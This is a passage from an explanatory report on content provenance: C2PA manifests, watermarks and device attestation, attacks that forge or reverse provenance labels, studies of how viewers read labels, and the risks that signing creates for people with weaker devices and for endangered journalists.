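C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly to the analysis, but earlier documents suggest what it might say. In its white paper, C2PA (2025) stresses that the standard builds on "battle-tested" technologies, including the type of certificate that secures websites. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the cryptography is well tested, but say that the way C2PA combines the parts is not. C2PA could also answer that it never promised to protect every byte of a file or to make all validators agree. That would be a fair reply on strong file integrity, since photographers do need to remove locations,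 but a weaker one on revocation, because a signature from a revoked key undermines even the limited promises C2PA does make.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An editor who doubts a manifest can also look for an invisible watermark, a faint pattern that many AI image generators add to the pixels. Software can detect it even after someone has removed the metadata. C2PA and the large platforms present manifests and watermarks as complementary, but the software that checks one usually doesn't check the other.

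In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, Nemecek, He and colleagues tested what happens when a file's manifest and watermark conflict. They generated 500 images and made seven versions of each, 3,500 files in all. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark and a manifest that truthfully declared the AI origin. The other four had a watermark and a manifest that mentioned only editing. For three of those four, the researchers first compressed the image, cropped it or imitated the effect of a screenshot.

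All 2,000 misleading manifests were valid. The researchers didn't need a stolen key, because C2PA doesn't require a signer to declare that AI made a picture. When they submitted one of these files to Verify, it described the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves, came from an unrecognised issuer.

The watermark contained 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the detector counted it as present if it read at least 75% of them correctly. In an image without a watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching. The standard deviation of the share that match is then

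√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 256) ≈ 0.031,

so the threshold is eight standard deviations above the expected 50%, and chance alone would almost never reach it. Even the worst-affected watermarked image still scored 90.2%.

A combined check that compared the watermark with the manifest classified all 3,500 files correctly, but the researchers had added both signals themselves and knew which watermark to look for. They tested only one watermarking method and no genuine photographs from signing cameras. They suggest that an ordinary Photoshop edit could produce the same contradiction between watermark and manifest, but their experiment used manifests they had written. The study shows that the contradiction is possible and that Verify doesn't check for it, but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

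A combined check also depends on a reliable watermark detector. In early 2026, the photographer Georg Berg uploaded a photo of four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Berg writes in Tellerrandstories (2026) that the picture began as a Canon raw file and was edited without generative AI. It had a valid manifest from Adobe. Gemini nevertheless reported that the image contained SynthID, Google's watermark, and that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of it. Google answered Berg's error report within about a minute with "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

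heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) blames the precision of Berg's editing, which it says created patterns that the detector mistook for AI. Another explanation is that the chatbot reported the detector's result wrongly. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described Gemini contradicting its own earlier SynthID result for the same video file. Whatever the cause, the combined check would have classified Berg's honest photograph as a fake with a valid signature.

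Even rare errors would matter if newsrooms used such a check routinely. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 signed photographs, 50 of which are disguised AI images. If the detector finds all 50 but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the genuine ones, it flags about 150 pictures, two thirds of them genuine. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends treating a conflict as a concrete reason to investigate. This is safer than automatic rejection because a person can ask the photographer for the raw file.

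### Attacks that reverse the label

Some attacks mislead viewers without any false statement in the manifest. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one of their examples, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The tool truthfully records that it modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss the whole scene as invented.

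In the opposite attack, the attacker gives a synthetic picture a manifest that labels it as captured by a camera. The attacker needs a certificate that validators trust, such as one stolen from another device. The forged Nikon and Pixel images had the same effect without a stolen key.

These attacks need different remedies. For the trivial AI edit, Young and colleagues want validators to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the changes. A viewer can then see that the tool altered a corner of the sky and not the people in the street. Marking changes won't help with a false camera claim, because the record itself is wrong. For that, the validator needs an up-to-date list of trusted signers.

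Young and colleagues also propose that public tools and platforms show only "high-confidence" results. They identified 60 possible combinations of results when a validator checks a file for a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Twenty qualify as high-confidence because either the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Investigators could still see weaker evidence, such as a fingerprint match.

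The combinations aren't equally common, so the 20 that qualify don't mean that a third of pictures would. Microsoft's researchers expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA spreads further.

Withholding weak results would prevent some reversals. For example, a watermark detector couldn't label Berg's photograph as AI on its own. But the proposal depends heavily on validators. Adobe's Inspect found a matching hash and a valid signature in the Nikon forgery, so a high-confidence label would have made the forgery more persuasive unless Inspect also checked for revocation. Young and colleagues accept that a validator can display a false camera claim as high-confidence if its list of trusted signers is unreliable.

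### How pictures lose their credentials

Requiring an exact hash match also excludes many pictures that people share. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't contain the old manifest, and a website that re-encodes a picture breaks the match even if the manifest survives.

News organisations have this problem in their own systems. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reports on a news-industry conference in Toronto that April, where speakers from CBC/Radio-Canada and Media Cluster Norway presented a framework for handling signed media, with input from more than 20 organisations. In Kaptur's summary of their view, the cryptography works but the systems that signed files pass through do not. For instance, older tools strip the metadata when a newsroom imports a file.

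NSA (2025) guidance recommends using watermarks and fingerprints to recover lost manifests, but a recovered manifest will not match the bytes of a re-encoded copy. Under Microsoft's proposal, the public would see no result for that copy, even though the watermark had led to the right record. Platforms could avoid some of these failures by checking the manifest when a user uploads a picture, before compressing it, and then signing the compressed version with the original listed as an ingredient. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform media after upload.

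According to Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it from January 2027. They warn that the law's broad wording could lead platforms to display ordinary metadata, which anyone can alter, alongside signed records. Displaying both would make the information users see less reliable.

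### Why a missing credential proves nothing

heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, an article from May 2026, describes a hope behind the spread of signing cameras and watermarks, that anything without either should one day be suspicious. A simple example shows how far off that day is. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 pictures online are genuine and 500 are fake, and that no fake has a valid credential.

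| Genuine pictures signed | Credentials that survive sharing | Genuine pictures without a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 450 | 53% |
| 80% | All | 100 | 83% |
| 80% | One in ten | 460 | 52% |

If few cameras sign, or if most sign but most credentials are lost before the pictures reach the viewer, the probability that an unsigned picture is fake stays close to the original 50%. A missing credential becomes useful evidence only when nearly all genuine pictures have credentials and keep them. Even when that probability is 83%, someone who disbelieved every unsigned picture would reject 100 genuine ones.

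More phones are starting to sign their photographs. In May 2026, heise online reported that Samsung's recent Galaxy phones were supposed to mark every image, which the Galaxy S25 did not do at its launch. Older photographs will still lack credentials, as will many new ones that have been sent through a messaging app or copied by screenshot.

### How people read the labels

A technically correct result does not protect viewers who misunderstand it. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what provenance, watermarks and fingerprints are for, and noted that platforms display the results in very different ways. Golaszewski and colleagues blame some of the misunderstanding on C2PA's supporters, whose promotional material has sometimes overstated what the technology can do.

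What viewers want to know is also disputed. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) argues that people ask for labels on fake pictures but really want to know which ones are real. But labelling only real photographs could lead viewers to assume that every unlabelled picture is fake, the reverse of the implied truth effect, which Google's engineers wanted to avoid.

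Few viewers are likely to resolve such doubts by checking for themselves. According to heise online, users in May 2026 still had to upload a file to several tools because many companies' tools could read only the marks from their own AI.

Young and colleagues leave detailed user studies to later work and ask C2PA to base its display standards on research. The trivial AI edit would make a good test. Researchers could show one group a genuine news photograph with a short "AI" label, and another group the same photograph with the original thumbnail and the edited area marked. They could ask both groups whether the event took place, which most viewers want to know and cannot learn directly from any label.

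## Who is left out when protection depends on the device?

Many people own devices that can't attach a credential to a picture, and even a clear label can't help when there is no credential to describe. Similarly, some bank applicants have only a PC or a phone too old to pass attestation. People with weaker devices may be easier to impersonate, banks may turn them away, and viewers may disbelieve what they film. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

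### What each device can prove

| Device | Secure hardware | What a bank can check | Signing at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New low-cost Android phone | Usually a protected area of the main processor; a separate chip is optional | The same labels as on an expensive phone, while updates keep coming | Only if the maker has added it |
| Older Android phone without updates | Similar, often with a factory-installed attestation key | No "strong" label on Android 13 or later | At best through an app |
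| PC with a webcam | Often a TPM, which doesn't cover the camera | Very little through a browser | No |
| Pixel 10 | Titan M2 security chip | All of Google's labels | Every JPEG photo |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Secure enclave and a signing sensor | App Attest | Still photos from the main camera, in an optional mode |
| Eligible Sony camera | Depends on the model | Not designed for identity checks | Still photos, with a yearly licence |

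*Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes how Android added key attestation in version 7.0 and an interface for separate security chips in version 9, without requiring any particular kind of trusted hardware. A new budget phone can therefore earn the same "strong" label as a Pixel 10, although its keys may be easier to extract for someone holding the phone. Even an expensive phone loses the label a year after its last security update. For attestation, the length of the maker's support matters more than the phone's price, and people who buy second-hand get only the remaining support.

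Signing at capture, by contrast, is still mainly a feature of expensive devices. Apple's Reference Image began on the main camera sensor of only two models, the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It relies on sensors Apple designed for those phones, so a software update alone can't bring it to older iPhones.

Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, after offering it only to news organisations since 2023. Stout lists ten eligible models: the Alpha 1, 1 II, 7 IV, 7 V, 7R V, 7R VI, 7S III and 9 III, and the FX3 and FX30 from the Cinema Line. The licence that lets the camera sign costs $24.99 a year. Sony charges separately for the reports that photographers share. One credit a month is free, 30 credits cost $7.99 a month and 100 cost $19.99. A photographer on the middle plan therefore pays

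$24.99 + 12 × $7.99 = $120.87

a year before tax. A professional who already owns one of these cameras can probably afford that, but Sony still reserves video verification for news organisations.

Owners of other brands have fewer options. Leica builds signing into several cameras, Canon offers it to news organisations, and Nikon has not restored its service. According to Stout, Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed C2PA but have not released a system, although PetaPixel counted Fujifilm among the makers that added support in 2024.

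### How many phones fall short

There is no good figure for the share of phones in use that lack recent patches or hardware-backed keys, or a breakdown by region or price. The closest figure is Google's estimate that its one-year rule would cut "strong" responses by about 14.5%. The estimate is of responses rather than phones, and it leaves out phones that could not get a "strong" response even before the rule.

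An average also hides differences between countries. Suppose a rich country supplied about 73% of the responses and a poor one supplied the rest. If 5% of responses lost the label in the rich country and 40% in the poor one, the overall loss would still be 14.5%. A bank in the poor country that relied on the average would badly underestimate how many customers it would lose.

Banks could fill much of this gap themselves by recording which attestation label each applicant's phone receives and counting how many of those who fail later prove by another route that they are genuine.

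### Whom an impersonator can target

A fraudster who opens an account in someone else's name chooses the device, and will choose the weakest one the bank accepts. The victim's own phone isn't involved, so having an old one doesn't make her easier to impersonate. If the bank lets applicants use a browser, the owner of an iPhone 18 Pro is as exposed as someone who has never owned a smartphone.

Her own phone matters more once she has an account. If the bank ties her login to a key in the phone's secure hardware, a thief on another device can't copy it. But if her phone has gone years without patches, malicious software can exploit more known flaws to take over the system and misuse the key.

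This reasoning from how the systems work is sound, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. Sellers classify attacks in their fraud figures by method or by the attacker's device, not by the victim's device, so we can't tell from those figures whether people with cheap or old phones are impersonated more often.

### Honest applicants whose phones fail

There is better evidence that attestation can shut out honest people, because the rules specify which phones will fail. Under the German guidelines for digital identity wallets, for instance, a phone with Android 13 and a 13-month-old patch fails, while one with Android 12 and a much older patch may pass, which the first phone's owner could reasonably consider unfair.

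Some well-protected phones fail Google's check. GrapheneOS users may install every security patch promptly, but they have replaced the manufacturer's certified system, which Google's "device" label requires. A bank could accept such phones by using Android Key Attestation instead.

Families that share a phone may be mistaken for fraudsters, because Apple and Google count recent attestations to catch one phone being used for many false applicants. Four relatives who open accounts on the same phone in a month could look like fraud. Apple advises against blocking users because of this count alone, which is especially important where sharing is common.

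An applicant who fails on a phone may try again in a PC browser, where a detector may be the bank's main defence against injected video. If 1,000 honest applicants did this, a detector like Verigram's would reject about 146 of them even at its loosest setting.

How a missing label can lead to a refusal is well documented, but none of this establishes how many people banks actually refuse. A missing label leads to a refusal only if the bank requires that label, and a bank can accept a lower one or offer another check.

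### Genuine footage without a signature

Signatures can make pictures more believable, as an experiment on news labels shows. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway in late 2024. The previews had no C2PA label, a small logo, a label with some details, or a full panel. Participants rated the images and the news source on seven-point scales.

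| Label | Change in image credibility | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Some details, including photographer, date and location | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +0.77 | +0.50 |

Most of the benefit came from the details in the labels, which included the photographer's name and location. This puts photographers who need to hide that information at a disadvantage. The logo alone had little effect on how people judged the images, and in the US it did not raise trust in the source. The effects may be smaller in daily life, since the experiment displayed the labels prominently and used mostly neutral stories about finance.

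The experiment shows that labelled pictures gain credibility, but it doesn't directly test whether unlabelled pictures lose credibility beside labelled ones. The researchers' shared data may allow a partial test. Each participant saw two sets of previews, usually with different labels, so someone could compare ratings of unlabelled pictures from people who had already seen labels with ratings from those who hadn't.

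In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labels on fakes affect belief in unlabelled images. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six genuine and six AI-made or AI-altered images and asked whether the events shown had happened. Some participants saw a warning on three of the AI images. The warnings reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled ones by about a fifth as much. Labels on genuine pictures might lower belief in unlabelled ones, but the effect would be small if it were of similar size.

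An incomplete credential may do more harm than having no credential. Feng et al. (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, found that incomplete provenance lowered trust even in honest media. One of their 12 test items paired an invalid credential with an accurately described photo of trucks on an empty street in Myanmar. A witness whose old app produces a broken manifest might therefore do better to publish the photo without it.

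Labels can also cast doubt on true material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

Outside the laboratory, people often judge recordings by who shares them. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined popular replies to two posts about audio recordings from Sudan's war. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 replies, 91.4% distrusted his denial and 1.9% accepted it. In March 2024, an Israeli presenter shared a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army. About 82% of 106 replies distrusted that post. Distrust of the presenter accounted for 37% of the reasons Mohamed identified, while AI accounted for 10.3%.

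A signature would have addressed few of those objections. But the sample contains only well-liked replies to two posts on X, and people who reply to politicians aren't representative of Sudan's population. The sample also can't show what will happen once audiences are used to signatures.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), a proposal for authenticating media, fairly argues that signing some files doesn't make unsigned footage any less verifiable than it was before, since any system that confirms some files leaves the rest unconfirmed. But it also concedes that in courts and under regulations, media from participating manufacturers would carry positive proof that other media lacked. A court or platform that required signatures would exclude unsigned media, whatever ordinary viewers believed. Software could have a similar effect, since the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in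 C2PA* warns that missing C2PA data can count against a file when systems use that data to measure trust.

### Witnesses and journalists in danger

Signing matters most where people have strong reasons to deny what a picture shows. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS says the group and its partner, the Guardian Project, began building their own capture tools about 15 years ago, after people claimed real footage from places such as Syria was false. They wanted every camera to have an "eyewitness mode". Gregory welcomes Apple's version partly because it works offline and doesn't collect a location.

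Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has tried to sign its journalism during wartime. By July 2026 it was testing Content Credentials for photos on its website, with audio and video to follow. Suspilne says BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras with C2PA support and for subscriptions to transfer and process the pictures. The certificate authority SSL.com provided free certificates. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) adds that the charity had support from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

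Two cameras are too few for Suspilne, a broadcaster with a national network of local channels, to cover a country at war. It can still sign pictures from ordinary phones when it publishes them. The signature confirms that a picture came from Suspilne, which helps expose fakes in its name, but viewers have to trust the editors' judgement about how the picture was taken.

Video is harder to keep signed from filming through editing. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that Sony released the first camcorder to support the C2PA standard in 2025. However, 小寺 notes that not all news footage can come from such cameras, and that specialised news-editing software doesn't support the standard.

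In Ukraine, pictures of an attack can also put lives at risk. The country's security service warned in October 2026 that footage of strikes and air defences can help Russia adjust repeat attacks, and that such footage is punishable by law (LB.ua, *СБУ закликає українців не знімати та не поширювати фото і відео*, 2026). Media representatives quoted in *Ukrainian police and emergency services defend restrictions on journalists* (Мирний, 2026) said that journalists delay publishing sensitive details, while anonymous Telegram channels often post them at once.

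With a trusted timestamp, a newsroom can hold a picture for a day and still prove that it existed soon after the strike. But by then the Telegram video has reached the public, whether or not it is signed. Editors also have to check that the manifest doesn't reveal an exact location they left out of the caption.

Signatures can also identify the photographer. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, examines this risk through seven scenarios. Around thirty experts reviewed them, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). In one scenario, quoted in Masnick's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs editing software, which by default adds her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers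 and workers and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file still contains her name.

A government could collect manifests from an activist's published work over time and map her movements from dates and places that each seem harmless. It could also require journalists to register their identity before their pictures may carry credentials. WITNESS points out that this would require no change to C2PA's specification. Viewers, too, can leave a record of what they have checked.

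These scenarios describe things the technology allows, but they aren't reports of actual cases, so they can't show how often credentials expose journalists. C2PA's own harms assessment, as quoted by the World Privacy Forum, says that tools built on the standard "may result in human rights violations".

Apple's design avoids the filmmaker's mistake by keeping names out of the finished picture, but it leaves a trace on the phone. According to Gregory, the phone moves the signed negative to the deleted photos once the picture has been developed and erases it after 30 days. If soldiers seize the phone before then, the negative could tie its owner to a picture published anonymously.

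In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show that she works for a known news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, in case a court orders it to. Cryptographic methods can let anyone check that a member of a group signed a file without revealing which member. But if one photographer misuses the system, the agency may be unable to tell who did it, and viewers may start to doubt everyone in the group.

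### Remedies and their costs

A bank can offer a video call or a branch visit to people whose devices fail the check. If 1,000 honest applicants a month each needed a 15-minute call, staff would spend 250 hours a month on calls, the work of about one and a half full-time employees. The security risk may be a bigger problem than the staff time, since fraudsters can also ask for a call and attempt a live face swap. A bank can limit the damage by keeping transfer limits low on a new account until the customer visits a branch or supplies stronger evidence. This seems better than refusing the customer, although someone far from any branch could remain restricted for a long time.

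Young and colleagues want checking tools to reflect how secure the signing device was. They also want the industry to prevent viewers from discrediting genuine media that lacks credentials. These aims can conflict. If an honest witness's photo is labelled "level 1" and appears next to a Pixel photo labelled "level 2", some viewers may take the lower grade as a sign of forgery. The experiment by Trattner and colleagues doesn't show whether they would, because its labels varied in detail, not in the security of the device. Platforms should test the wording on genuine pictures from cheap phones before adopting it.

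ProofMode, a free app that grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, lets people who can't buy a special camera sign their photographs. An app can't make up for a missing secure sensor, so the most dependable thing it adds is probably a timestamp. If an outside authority timestamps a hash of the whole file five minutes after an explosion, a forger would have had only those five minutes to make a convincing fake. Timestamping works on old phones too, but it needs a connection, and it doesn't protect against fakes of events that a forger could have planned for.

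Mohamed recommends that Sudan begin with fact-checking, tiplines for suspicious material, and lessons that prepare audiences for false claims, then add more technical measures as its institutions develop. Fact-checkers can check an unsigned video against footage from other witnesses or the buildings in view. This takes skilled people many hours and can't keep pace with everything posted during a war. But it can help a witness with any phone, and it tests whether the scene is what the caption says, which a signature can't do.

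Governments could require every new phone to include secure hardware and support photo signing. Makers would pass on at least some of the cost to buyers, and makers of the cheapest phones have the least room to absorb it. The benefit would also arrive slowly. If people kept phones for six years and replaced them at an even rate, only a third of phones would comply after two years. People who buy second-hand would be among the last to benefit. Requiring longer security updates could help sooner if the rule covered phones already on sale, and it would keep more of those phones eligible for the "strong" label.
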